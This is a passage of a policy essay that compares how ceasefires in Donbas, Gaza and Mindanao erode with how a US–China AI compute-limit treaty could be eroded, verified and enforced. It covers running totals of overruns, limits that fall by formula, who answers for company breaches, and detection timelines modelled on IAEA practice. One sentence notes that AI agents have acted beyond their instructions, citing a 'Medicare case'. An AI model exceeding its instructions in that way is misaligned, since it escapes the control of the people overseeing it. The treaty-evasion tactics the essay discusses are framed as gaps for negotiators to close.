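### Fearon's model of repeated concessions

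Schelling's victim loses because the rules are unclear, but a government that understood everything could lose in the same way. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that divide a territory. The more territory a state holds, the better its chance of winning a war. In each period, state 1 proposes a new division, and state 2 either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war takes the whole territory.

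The whole territory is worth 1 per period. Let *y* be state 1's old share, *x* its new share, *p* its chance of winning a war, *c* the cost of war to state 2, and *D* the discount factor. If state 2 values territory in proportion to its size, state 1 takes the largest *x* that state 2 will accept, which satisfies:

(1 − *p*(*y*)) / (1 − *D*) − *c* = (1 − *x*) + *D*[(1 − *p*(*x*)) / (1 − *D*) − *c*]

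The left side is state 2's expected payoff from fighting now, at the old odds. The right side is its payoff from one more period holding its remaining territory, plus the discounted value of fighting next period at worse odds.

In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and the equation reduces to *x* = *y* + *c*(1 − *D*)². With *D* = 0.9 and *c* = 2, state 1 gains two percentage points per period. Starting from an even split, it holds 80% after 15 periods. War is then worth nothing to state 2, because a 20% chance of winning territory worth 10 is worth 2, which equals the cost of fighting, so state 1 can take the rest. If state 1 had demanded 80% at the start, state 2 would have fought, because war would have been worth 3 to it and accepting the demand only 0.2.

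State 2 expects all of this. It gives way because each small loss is no worse for it than a war, and because state 1 cannot credibly promise to stop. This is the commitment problem again, and better monitoring wouldn't solve it.

Fearon found that the process can stop at a rough balance if extra territory adds little to a state's military strength. If it adds a lot, the state that starts out ahead ends up with everything or nearly everything. War becomes possible when a single gain changes the odds abruptly, as when a state takes the far side of a mountain range.

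By analogy, a rival might tolerate a training run 5% over a compute limit because the extra computation would probably add little. The rival would have more reason to resist a step that let AI systems take over most AI research, since that could abruptly shift the two sides' relative strength.

### Taking land without asking

States seem to prefer seizing territory to demanding it. In *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017), the political scientist Dan Altman compared the two methods between 1918 and 2016. In a fait accompli, a state seizes land and leaves the other side to accept the loss or fight. According to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?*, Altman counted 112 such seizures, but only 13 cases in which a public threat made another state hand over land.

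Unclear boundaries made land easier to seize. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 took place in a "gray area", such as an ambiguous stretch of border or an island lying awkwardly between two countries. States were more likely to gain land there without starting a war.

Dan Altman's 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024. Before 1945, states often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Now they more often seize a small region and try to avoid war, though miscalculated seizures have set off many of the wars since 1945, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

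The comparison of 112 with 13 leaves out private threats, which may have led some governments to give up land. The figures also don't show how often a state that took land later came back for more.

### Advances between the lines in Donbas

The Minsk agreements set a contact line in eastern Ukraine, but in places a strip that neither army held, often called the grey zone, lay between the two sides. Both sides had agreed not to move their positions forward, according to the OSCE mission's deputy head, Hug (2017), in *Pikuzy*, but both did. Most of the examples below come from Aliyev (2018), in *Ukraine's 'Creeping Advances'*, which covers the Ukrainian side more closely than the separatist one.

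| Date | Place | Reported move |
|---|---|---|
| From December 2015 | Pikuzy, near Mariupol | Both sides closed in on the village with trenches, checkpoints and mines |
| October 2016 | Strip near Svitlodarsk | Ukraine took ground that separatists had occupied in 2015 |
| Late 2016 | Industrial zone of Avdiivka | Ukraine moved in; separatists attacked in January 2017 but failed to retake it |
| December 2016 | Novoluhanske | Ukraine took a town of 4,000 people |
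| December 2017 | Hladosove and Travneve | Ukraine took two villages |
| February to May 2018 | Grey zone, as far as the outskirts of Horlivka | Ukraine advanced about 10 kilometres |

In RFE/RL's *Anxious Ukraine Risks Escalation In 'Creeping Offensive'*, the Ukrainian commander at Novoluhanske described how his men drove in at 1 p.m. in trucks like those the local pig farm used and took the town without firing a shot. The separatists noticed at 8:45 p.m. and began shelling. Afterwards the two sides were only 350 metres apart, with a cemetery between them.

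Ukraine's defence minister, Stepan Poltorak, told RFE/RL that Ukraine had not violated the agreement because its troops had not crossed the contact line, and that the other side had committed significant violations. The chief of the general staff, Viktor Muzhenko, said that his troops fired only in response and were strengthening their control of several settlements, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine tightens control over several towns in Donbas*. Officials also said they needed to stop smuggling. A military analyst in Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian forces creep into war’s gray zone* said instead that the general staff wanted Novoluhanske in order to make its own forces safer.

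Separatist reports described the advances as seizures of towns in the grey zone. DFRLab's *Changes in the Line of Contact in the Donbas* rejected that description because the Minsk agreements designate only a contact line, not a grey zone. But Aliyev points out that a memorandum of 19 September 2014 forbade offensive operations by either side. Ukraine could therefore have broken the agreement without crossing the line. In The Irish Times' *Ukraine’s peace prospects fizzling out as fighting flares up*, Hug criticised both sides for creeping into the buffer zones that had separated them.

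Some advances were also hard to date. Satellite images studied by DFRLab show a probable Ukrainian position about 1,200 metres north of Travneve growing between March and October 2016, more than a year before the reported capture of the village. Without a dated map of who held what at the start, a monitor could easily mistake an old position for a new advance, or the reverse.

Hug wrote that sudden flare-ups in the fighting were "always preceded by forward moves", and named Avdiivka, Svitlodarsk and Zholobok as examples from 2017. Armies that are closer together have more chances to clash. However, forward moves were so common that some would have come before almost any flare-up, so the pattern is only modest evidence that the moves caused the violence.

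### The Yellow Line in Gaza

After the October 2025 ceasefire, Israel was expected to stay in roughly 53% of the Gaza Strip, behind a boundary known as the Yellow Line. In July 2026 Israel's Security Cabinet heard that the army controlled up to 70%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel now controls up to 70% of the Gaza Strip*. The same month, *ישראל השתלטה על שני שלישים מרצועת עזה במהלך הפסקת האש* (Tahel, 2026) put the share at two-thirds and described an additional "Orange Line" that moved without warning or coordination, leaving more than 14,000 households "trapped". Residents and Hamas officials said Israel had also moved the yellow concrete blocks forward, according to a Reuters report carried by South China Morning Post, *Gazans uprooted as Israel expands ‘yellow line’ military zone* (2026).

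Some of this ground may have changed hands again in August. The Yeshiva World's *Israel Quietly Relinquished Territory In The Gaza Strip* (2026) reported an account by David Makovsky of the Washington Institute, an American think tank, who said Israeli sources had told him that Israel quietly withdrew from the Orange Line, as President Trump wanted. Israel National News' *Did Israel quietly withdraw in Gaza at Trump’s request?* (2026) described the withdrawal as reducing Israeli-held territory from over 60% of Gaza to 53%.

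*IDF advances Yellow Line deeper into Gaza, Palestinian reports say* (Ben Kimon and Halabi, 2026) puts the figure at about 64% by 11 October and cites Palestinian reports that Israeli troops had pushed the line forward by dozens of metres. Israel may have retaken the ground within two months, or it may never have fully withdrawn. The reports may also have measured control differently.

Moving a line by dozens of metres at a time can add up. Gaza covers about 365 square kilometres, so the difference between 53% and 64% of its area is about 40 square kilometres. Moving a 40-kilometre line forward by 50 metres takes two square kilometres, so twenty such moves would make up the difference.

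Israeli defence officials told Ben Kimon and Halabi that moving the line gave the army better control of places where Hamas was regrouping or preparing attacks. They want to meet attackers well before the border, a lesson they draw from the Hamas attack of October 2023. These reasons explain why Israel wants the ground, but they don't show that the ceasefire allowed Israel to take it. Israel could argue that Hamas broke the agreement first, and Netanyahu has accused Hamas of a "blatant violation" for failing to disarm. Mladenov, the Board of Peace's representative, rejected a similar argument at the Security Council in November. According to The Jerusalem Post, he said that neither party could treat the other's delay as "a license for its own inaction".

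If the August withdrawal took place, it suggests that a powerful ally can reverse gradual gains. The October figure suggests that the ally must keep watching afterwards.

### Small breaches of an AI limit

The two ceasefires suggest how a government might erode an AI restraint agreement, if one existed. Suppose an agreement allows training runs of up to 10²⁶ calculations. A developer goes 5% over and blames a bad estimate, and the other government does not object. If each later run is 5% larger than the one before, the runs reach 16% over the original limit after three increases, 34% after six and 80% after twelve (1.05¹² ≈ 1.80). The twelfth run would use about 52,000 H100 chips for 100 days, compared with 29,000 for a run at the original limit.

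Disputes over what counts as an AI chip or a training run would be the equivalent of Altman's grey areas. Scher and Thiergart expect an agreement to define some chips as AI chips and exempt the rest, and perhaps to exempt sites with few chips, even though several such sites might together carry out a large training run. They also doubt that measurements such as power use could show what chips were doing if a determined state tried to hide it. A developer could describe part of a training run as testing or scientific simulation, and inspectors without access to the code would struggle to prove otherwise.

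A government could also ask for exemptions. If the joint commission exempts 4% of a country's chips for medical research, it will find it awkward to refuse the same for weather forecasting, and then for defence against cyberattacks. Eight exemptions of that size would put 32% of the chips outside the limit, even if every request was sincere.

### Moving work to an unregulated stage

Developers build a large language model in stages. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, has usually taken the most computation. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. Inference is the computation the finished model uses to answer questions or carry out tasks, and using more of it can often improve the model's performance on hard problems.

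Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pretraining but say that future agreements may need to cover post-training or inference. If a limit of 10²⁶ applied only to pretraining, a developer could stop pretraining at 9 × 10²⁵ and spend another 6 × 10²⁵ on post-training, using 50% more computation than the limit seems to allow without breaching it. Negotiators could prevent this by applying the limit to all the training that goes into a model, including the computation that other models use to produce its training data. Inference is harder to cap because it also serves ordinary customers.

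Ceasefires may likewise restrain one kind of violence more than others. *Does Violence End* (Yamada, 2026), a working paper for a student research programme at the University of Toronto, compared violent events in the 12 months before and after each of 1,890 ceasefire agreements took effect in civil wars between 1989 and 2020. Battles between governments and rebels fell by 28%, while fighting between non-state groups fell by 9%, which could be due to chance. Non-state fighting therefore became 26% more common relative to battles, although the amount of it did not increase.

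The evidence is tentative. In another of Yamada's models, battles fall by only 12%, which could be due to chance. The paper doesn't compare these conflicts with similar ones that had no ceasefire, and parties may tend to sign when fighting is at a peak and likely to fall anyway. Yamada also can't tell whether anyone deliberately switched from one kind of violence to another.

After ceasefires that were only promises to stop fighting, non-state violence rose by about 27% in absolute terms, while all three kinds of violence that Yamada studied fell after definitive ceasefires. Selection may explain the difference, as in other comparisons between classes of ceasefire. For AI, the paper is a reason to check whether a fall in large pretraining runs has come with a rise in other work that produces equally capable systems.

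### Stronger systems within the same limit

A fixed compute limit can lose its effect even if everyone obeys it, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer calculations. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Epoch AI, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of roughly five to 14 months. The table shows how much computation today's methods would need to match later training runs at a fixed limit.

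| Time since the agreement | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 2 years | 3.3 times | 8 times | 28 times |
| 3 years | 5.9 times | 23 times | 147 times |

Even at the slowest of these rates, one year of lawful progress has the same effect as twelve tolerated overruns of 5%.

Falling prices are a poor guide to these gains. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That is the cost of using models, which can also fall because of cheaper chips, smaller models or competition between sellers. Negotiators who mistook this figure for training efficiency would cut a limit of 10²⁶ to 7.7 × 10²⁴ after a year. If the compute needed for training halves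 every eight months, the limit should fall only to 3.5 × 10²⁵.

The eight-month estimate may be out of date. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, studied OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. It calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger runs may explain part of this, so the figure can't be converted directly into a new halving time. But standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, so better methods are probably part of the explanation.

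METR also reported in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. Growing computing power and better methods both contribute to that trend, so abilities would probably grow more slowly under a compute limit, though nobody knows how much more slowly.

A government that benefits from efficiency gains has not broken a promise, so punishing it would make little sense. The agreement needs separate remedies for small breaches and for a limit that has become too loose.

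### Keeping a running total

The joint commission could keep the original limit as its baseline and add up every overrun, including the ones it had excused. In the earlier example, it would record the second run as 10% over the limit and the third as 16% over, whatever it had decided about the first. The two governments could also agree that tolerating a breach never makes it lawful. They would need an agreed inventory of chips and sites from the first day, or they would argue about old and new positions, as the parties did around Travneve.

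A running total can also reveal breaches too small for a single measurement to show. Suppose inspectors estimate each month how much computation a government uses, with a standard error of 5%. A government using exactly its quota would appear to be at least 5% over in about 16% of months, so one such reading is weak evidence of a breach. Over twelve months, random errors partly cancel, and the standard error of the average falls to 1.4% (5% divided by √12). An average reading of 5% over the quota would be about 3.5 standard errors too high, which would happen by chance less than once in 3,000 tries.

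A meter that always reads 5% high would make a compliant government look as if it were cheating. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem at plants that handle plutonium in bulk. At a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

The agreement could require the commission to meet whenever overruns in the past year added up to, say, 10% of the original limit. Salami tactics work because governments find it awkward to make an accusation over something trivial, and under this rule neither government would have to. The commission could then use the response sequence as if the overruns were one larger breach.

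A government that knew the trigger could stop just short of it, at 9%. The trigger would still cap the damage, and negotiators could allow for the excess by setting the limit slightly lower. But the total should not reset each year for breaches that last. If it did, a government could add undeclared chips equal to 9% of its quota every year and be 45% over after five years.

Inspectors could also apply Schelling's advice about unpredictability by choosing one in ten minor overruns at random and investigating each of those as thoroughly as a major breach. A developer that committed twelve minor overruns would have a 72% chance of facing at least one full investigation. Because both sides would have agreed to the lottery, neither could take an investigation as an insult. For exemptions, the simplest remedy is to cap their combined total at perhaps 5% of chips and give each one an expiry date.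 Any new exemption would then have to fit under the same cap as the existing ones.

### Revising the limit by formula

A running total of violations would stay at zero even as better methods made the limit obsolete, so the two governments would have to lower the limit from time to time. Park found that more flexible civil-war ceasefires failed sooner, which suggests a risk in leaving these reductions to yearly talks, since each government would have a reason to build up its position beforehand.

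A formula agreed in advance would remove much of that incentive. If *L*₀ is the original limit, *t* the number of months since the agreement and *H* the halving time, the limit would be:

*L*(*t*) = *L*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*H*)

With *H* = 8, a limit of 10²⁶ would fall to 3.5 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.25 × 10²⁵ after two. Park's data, mostly on ceasefires that left big questions unresolved, don't test a rule like this. A precedent outside security policy is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which set dated cuts and let its members tighten them without writing a new treaty. But its members did not fear that the chemicals would give a rival a military advantage.

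Choosing *H* would be difficult. A fixed schedule leaves nothing to argue about later, but it could be badly wrong. If the schedule assumed eight months and the true figure was five, a permitted run after two years would achieve about 3.5 times as much as one at the start. If the true figure was 14 months, it would achieve only about 40% as much, and developers would complain with good reason.

The alternative is to measure progress as it happens. Every six months, a neutral laboratory could train small test models with the best published methods and record how much computation they needed to reach a fixed score. These tests would miss any methods that companies kept secret. A government could also try to influence the result, for example by discouraging its companies from publishing improvements so that the limit stayed high. Governments would then still be bargaining, but over how to measure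 progress.

A reasonable compromise would start with a fixed schedule and let measurements adjust *H* only within an agreed range, such as five to 14 months. Going outside that range would need a new agreement. This would leave less to dispute than open talks, though the terms would be less rigid than those Park argues for.

The formula could also change the balance between the two countries. If it worked perfectly, the best system anyone could lawfully train would stay about as capable as before, and the country that was behind could catch up. The United States could accept the formula at the start and still regret the change in balance later, so the problem of shifting strength that Werner raised would remain.

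A falling limit is also harder to verify. After two years on the eight-month schedule, about 3,600 H100 chips could complete a run at the limit in 100 days. That is well below the roughly 10,000 that outsiders might detect from satellite images and power use, so inspectors would have to rely more on chip registers and visits to smaller sites.

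## Violations by actors the signatories do not control

As a compute limit falls, more companies and smaller data centres can break it, so a government is more likely to find that someone on its territory has broken it without permission. Its rival must then decide whether to treat the breach as the government's own. Ceasefire parties face a similar decision when a local commander fires against orders, or when an armed group that never signed launches an attack.

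| The signatory's part in it | In a ceasefire | Under a compute limit | A reasonable demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered it | The general staff sends troops over the line | A ministry trains a forbidden system in secret | The full response sequence |
| Tolerated it | Leaders know a commander is raiding villages and leave him in post | A regulator ignores a company's undeclared chips | Action by a deadline, after which the breach counts as the government's own |
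| Could not restrain a subordinate | A commander ignores an order to withdraw | A company deceives its regulator | Correction, punishment of those responsible and better controls |
| Had no authority over the violator | A group outside the agreement attacks | A foreign company trains a system in a third country | Help in stopping it |

A violation that a signatory's leaders did not order can look to the other side like one they did. In April 2015, during a ceasefire that Colombia's FARC guerrillas had declared on their own, FARC fighters killed eleven soldiers in an ambush. It was unclear whether the attackers were dissidents or thought they were following orders. The president resumed air strikes. Five weeks later a military operation killed at least 26 guerrillas and the FARC called off its ceasefire, according to International Crisis Group's *Colombia Peace Process*. Admitting that a unit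 had disobeyed would have cast doubt on whether the FARC's leaders could get their fighters to honor a peace deal. Leaders in that position have a reason to defend an attack they did not order, which makes them look guilty of it.

### Stedman's account of spoilers

Some violators, unlike a sentry who panics, want to destroy the agreement. Stedman (2000), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, calls them spoilers, meaning leaders and parties who see an emerging peace as a threat to their power, beliefs or interests and use violence to undermine it.

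An inside spoiler has signed the agreement and usually cheats secretly. It complies enough to seem sincere while keeping the forces it would need to attack. An outside spoiler is more likely to use open violence, such as assassinating moderates.

Stedman also sorts spoilers by their aims. A limited spoiler wants something specific, such as security for its followers or a share of power, and may settle if it gets it. A total spoiler wants complete power and compromises only as a tactic. A greedy spoiler demands more when it has little to lose by doing so and less when it has a lot to lose. Stedman recommends concessions for limited spoilers, where the other parties can accept them, and long-term use of rewards and penalties to teach greedy ones the rules. Total spoilers have to be defeated, or the peace has to go ahead without them.

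A response that works on one party obstructing a peace agreement can encourage another. In Rwanda in 1994, the UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless President Habyarimana carried out the peace agreement he had signed. The threat put pressure on him, but it emboldened Hutu extremists outside the agreement, who wanted the UN to leave and went on to commit genocide.

Stedman's advice depends on identifying the type of spoiler in time. Analysts could not agree on whether Habyarimana was an extremist or a pragmatist afraid of his own followers. Stedman calls his findings provisional, and they rest on five cases from the 1990s.

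A spoiler could undermine an AI agreement without violence. For example, a company that stood to lose from a compute limit could break it in the hope that the rival government would withdraw. Kydd and Walter (2002) argue in *Sabotaging the Peace* that extremist violence deliberately exploits the uncertainty between moderates trying to make peace. A company could exploit the same uncertainty by committing a breach it wanted inspectors to find. However, most companies that broke a limit would probably just want a better product, and ordinary penalties should work better on them than on a committed spoiler.

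### Two commanders in Mindanao

The ceasefire between the Philippine government and the MILF rebels shows how hard it can be to tell whether leaders tolerate a violation or cannot prevent it. In January 2005, forces loyal to the MILF commander Ameril Umbra Kato attacked army positions. The attack surprised the MILF's leaders, according to International Crisis Group's *The Philippines* (2008). They suspended Kato and his deputy for a year and deactivated his command, but his local following made it doubtful that this changed much. The monitoring bodies helped peace talks resume, and by April the two sides had agreed on several points.

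In August 2008 the Philippine Supreme Court blocked the signing of an agreement on Moro land. Two MILF commanders, Kato and another known as Bravo, attacked villages, and by mid-October the renewed fighting had displaced about 390,000 people. The MILF's leaders ordered Kato in writing to withdraw and sent an envoy, but he did not comply at first. They later said that he did withdraw and that the government had given them too little time. An army officer said that only military operations had made him leave.

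International Crisis Group's *The Philippines* (2009) distinguishes sharply between Kato and Bravo. Kato was a respected religious teacher with thousands of followers and was loyal to the MILF's chairman, so the leadership did not want to alienate him. Bravo did not listen to the chairman at all. The MILF's response to Kato was therefore closer to tolerance, whereas it could not restrain Bravo.

The chairman called publicly for the attacks to stop. An army spokesman told Time that the commanders were "just plain criminals" because they had defied their leaders. The government would end its operations only when it had captured them or the MILF had handed them over. The MILF wanted the Malaysian-led monitoring team to investigate them for ceasefire violations, but most of that team went home in November. Both sides were partly right, since killing villagers can be both a crime and a ceasefire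 violation, but they had not agreed on how to handle an act that was both.

The International Crisis Group suggested restricting the commanders' movements first and then letting a new international team investigate. An early freeze on a company's disputed computing work would serve the same purpose under a compute limit. The breakdown in Mindanao was only partial. An official on the government side said the ceasefire committees were still working in areas under 16 of the MILF's 19 base commands.

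### What the statistics show about outsiders

Armed groups often stay outside a ceasefire. Park found that this happened with 32 of the 50 civil-war agreements in the sample (64%). The presence of these groups had no significant effect on violations in any of Park's models.

The first model's coefficient of −0.16, with a standard error of 0.35, gives a hazard ratio of 0.85 and a 95% interval of 0.43 to 1.69. Armed outsiders might therefore more than halve the hazard or raise it by more than two-thirds. With that standard error, armed outsiders would have to multiply the hazard by about 2.7 for Park to have an 80% chance of finding a significant effect. The measure also does not distinguish a small gang from a strong rebel army.

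Park counts only violence that involves signatories' forces, so an attack by outsiders alone does not count as a failure. The result is therefore about whether outsiders provoke the signatories into breaking their own agreement. Selection could hide this effect, because parties may refuse to sign an agreement while a dangerous group remains outside it.

In data on 82 peace agreements signed in civil wars between 1989 and 2003, when a conflict had several rebel groups, leaving at least one out of the agreement was associated with an 84% higher risk that some party would return to war. The risk of war between the signatories was 25% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Colombia, for example, the government and a smaller rebel group, the EPL, signed a peace agreement in 1991 and kept it for 13 years while the FARC fought on. These were peace agreements rather than ceasefires,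 but they suggest that signatories can often keep their promises to each other despite an outsider's violence.

However, Joseph Young and Michael Findley found that terrorism by fringe groups can derail peace processes during civil wars, and that attacks after a lull often lead to renewed war, according to American University (2016). Duursma and Fliervoet (2020) argue in *Fueling Factionalism?* that peace processes make rebel groups more likely to split. Signatories can plan for a hostile group they already know about, but they may be unprepared for a faction that breaks away later. The main comparison of the 82 agreements leaves out groups that emerged after the signing, so it may understate this danger.

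Outsiders may matter more for AI than these averages suggest. The Colombian government could keep its peace with the EPL because the FARC's attacks did not strengthen the EPL. A company in a third country that trained a system far above the limit could overtake both signatories, and each would then have a reason to abandon the limit even if it still trusted the other.

### Secret projects, foreign companies and released models

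Responsibility is simplest to assign for **secret state projects**. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for its soldiers and officials acting in their official capacity, even when they disobey orders. If an intelligence agency hid a training run from the president, the run would still be the state's violation. A president's sincerity may also achieve little if powerful officials reject the agreement. Park recounts that Sierra Leone's army opposed the peace agreement the government signed with rebels in November 1996, and that a coup the following May made the agreement obsolete.

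Finding out who ordered a run would be harder because, as Harack and colleagues point out, states cannot reliably learn in detail what other states compute. A government could therefore present its own project as a company's misconduct, and its rival would need records and interviews to test that claim.

**Third countries** are not bound by a treaty they have not signed. The United States and China could still regulate their own companies' work abroad, including work on rented chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires members to apply its prohibitions to their nationals anywhere. Such rules would not cover a foreign company that trained a system in its own country. To address that gap, the signatories could sell advanced chips only to countries that accepted monitoring, although Harack and colleagues warn that such transfers depend on the recipient's ability to show that it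 is not misusing what it receives. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that had not joined, which gave them a reason to join. Chip restrictions would be less effective once a third country could make its own chips.

**Released models** are the hardest to control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and neither the developer nor its government can recall the copies. A release that was lawful at the time should not become a violation later. But someone could download a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ calculations and train it with another 3 × 10²⁵. The total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, although no single training run had reached 10²⁶.

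If a released model's original training counts toward the limit, anyone whose further training takes the total over the limit has broken it. People could get around the limit by building on released models if only the new training counts. Counting both is safer, but inspectors would then have to look for fairly small amounts of additional training. A government could at least require a licence for future releases of models trained near the limit.

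AI agents have also sometimes acted beyond their instructions, as in the Medicare case, which adds a source of incidents that no person intended.

### What a government owes for its companies

States are usually less responsible for the acts of private people than for those of their officials. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that Iran had failed in its own duty to protect the embassy, but did not attribute the initial attack to Iran. It held that the occupation became Iran's act once its leaders endorsed it. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is stricter, making states responsible for their companies' activities in space and requiring them to authorise and continually supervise those activities.

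The space rule is the better model for correcting a breach of a compute limit. Whoever caused the breach, the government with authority over the company should have to stop the run, secure the model and give up as much computing time as the run used. Otherwise a country could gain from forbidden work by showing that a private company had done it. Penalties against the government should depend more on what it knew and did.

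To meet that duty, a government would need control over its companies before a violation occurred. It could license every data centre above a certain number of chips and require developers to register any training run above perhaps a tenth of the limit. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who rented large amounts of computing power. National inspectors would need the right to visit without notice and to read the same records as treaty inspectors. Exempting small data centres could leave a large gap in oversight if developers learn to train efficiently across scattered sites.

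Fines would have to be very large to deter violations. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing for a run of 10²⁶ calculations would cost about $140 million. If a company expected to make $1 billion from the forbidden model and had a 40% chance of being caught, only a fine above $2.5 billion would make the breach unprofitable on average. If the government also confiscated the model before it had earned anything, a fine above $1.5 billion would be enough. Many start-ups could not pay either sum, so the law would also need to provide for revoking their licences and punishing the executives who approved the run.

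A company's breach should count as the government's own violation if the government had not put the agreed controls in place, or if it knew about the breach and failed to act by the deadline. It should also count if the government would have known about the breach by using its controls, because otherwise officials would have an incentive not to inspect. A government that inspected properly and was still deceived would have to correct the breach but would face no further penalty.

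This test has a practical weakness because it requires each country to judge the quality of its rival's inspections. Chinese officials might doubt that Washington was unable to stop a company that also worked for the US military, and American officials might assume that any large Chinese company acts with the state's approval. The joint commission could reduce these disputes by agreeing in advance on minimum staffing and inspection rates.

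### Leniency for breaches that a government discloses

The agreement could also reduce the penalty when a government promptly reports and corrects a breach it did not authorise. Suppose a government discovers that it failed to supervise a company that broke the limit. If the full penalty is 10 and inspectors have a 40% chance of finding the breach on their own, the expected penalty for staying silent is 4, so the government has a reason to confess only if the penalty for a disclosed breach is below 4. Prompt disclosure also gives the rival time to respond and some evidence that the government controls its companies. The MILF's suspension of Kato in 2005 is a modest precedent, since the talks recovered after the leadership acted against its own commander.

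The main objection to leniency is that a government could order a breach, let it run and then "discover" it. If the breach was worth 3.5, the expected penalty of 4 would deter it, but with a reduced penalty of 3 the government could confess and still gain 0.5. Deleting the model would remove most of the gain, but the engineers would remember what they had learned. Leniency might also make governments less careful about preventing breaches, and some would confess only when they heard that inspectors were coming.

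Aviation has a narrower version of the rule. American pilots who report an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. Under an AI agreement, a government could receive leniency only if it opened its records, corrected the breach in full and reported it before the commission asked about it. As with accident reports, inspectors could still investigate, and the overrun would count toward the running total.

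The discount should also shrink with repetition. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a government uses companies as cover. Such a government reports an "unauthorised" breach in half of all years, and an honest government reports one in a tenth of years. The rival should raise its estimate to 36% after one breach, and to 93% after breaches in three consecutive years. A first disclosure could therefore earn a large reduction in the penalty, a second a small reduction, and a third within a few years no reduction.

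## Whether detection and response come in time: a compute limit worked through

Leniency for prompt disclosure makes sense partly because early news gives the other government time to act. An agreement can have honest inspectors and well-chosen penalties and still fail because both come too late. A compute limit passes the test of timeliness if:

detection + attribution + decision + effect < time to an irreversible advantage

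Each term is a length of time. Detection lasts from the start of the violation to the first credible signal, and attribution lasts from that signal to a finding about who was responsible. The injured government then needs time to choose a response, and the response takes time to have an effect.

Ceasefires can often survive a late response. An army that loses a village to a surprise advance still has most of its forces, and it can bargain or fight for the village months later. Delay is more dangerous if the violator meanwhile grows strong enough to ignore the response.

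### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

Nuclear inspectors have long used part of this test. The IAEA starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material a state would need for one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency then estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon if everything else were ready. These conversion times guide how quickly inspectors should be able to notice that a significant quantity is missing.

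| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as pure oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goal is to detect a theft within one month, but a state could turn the stolen metal into weapon parts about three weeks before that deadline. The goal is presumably a compromise, since weekly inspections would cost far more and disrupt the plants.

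The goals cover only detection, and the later steps can take much longer. An exile group revealed Iran's hidden enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA's board formally found Iran in breach in September 2005, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the revelation.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lengthened the time a violation would take. It limited Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. This gave other governments more time to respond without requiring them to decide faster.

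### Equivalents for chips and training runs

For a compute limit, the equivalent of a significant quantity is the computation needed to produce a forbidden model. The conversion time in days is that amount divided by the number of calculations the available chips can perform per day. At 40% of peak speed, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a day, so a training run of 10²⁶ calculations takes about 2.9 million chip-days.

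| H100 chips in use | Days to complete the run | Share complete on day 30 | Share complete on day 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 293 | 10% | 38% |
| 20,000 | 146 | 21% | 76% |
| 29,000 | About 100 | 30% | Finished |
| 100,000 | 29 | Finished | Finished |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | Finished | Finished |

Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for uses of thousands of AI chips over multiple months. As a rough example, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ calculations, or 15% of the limit assumed here.

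The nuclear comparison is weaker in two ways. First, better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given model, while the physics of plutonium doesn't change. Second, more plutonium lets a state make more bombs, but more chips can also let it finish its first forbidden model sooner.

Even with better detection, a large cluster could finish a prohibited run before other governments respond. Suppose a country lawfully holds a million H100-equivalent chips and openly breaks the agreement. If all the chips could work together, they would finish the run in three days, before most governments could agree on a response. In practice the chips would be spread across many buildings and would work together less efficiently, but even a tenth of them could finish in a month.

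Negotiators could lengthen the conversion time, as the Iran deal did. For instance, the limits on data links between groups of chips that Scher and Thiergart favour would force a violator to rewire its data centres before starting a run. If we assume the rewiring took 60 days, a violator would need 63 days to complete a three-day run, and inspectors would have a good chance of seeing the work.

### A breach from first signal to response

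Suppose the United States and China agree to limit each training run to 10²⁶ calculations. A company in one of them begins a forbidden run on 29,000 H100s in a data centre it has declared as a site for ordinary customers. All the delays that follow are assumptions.

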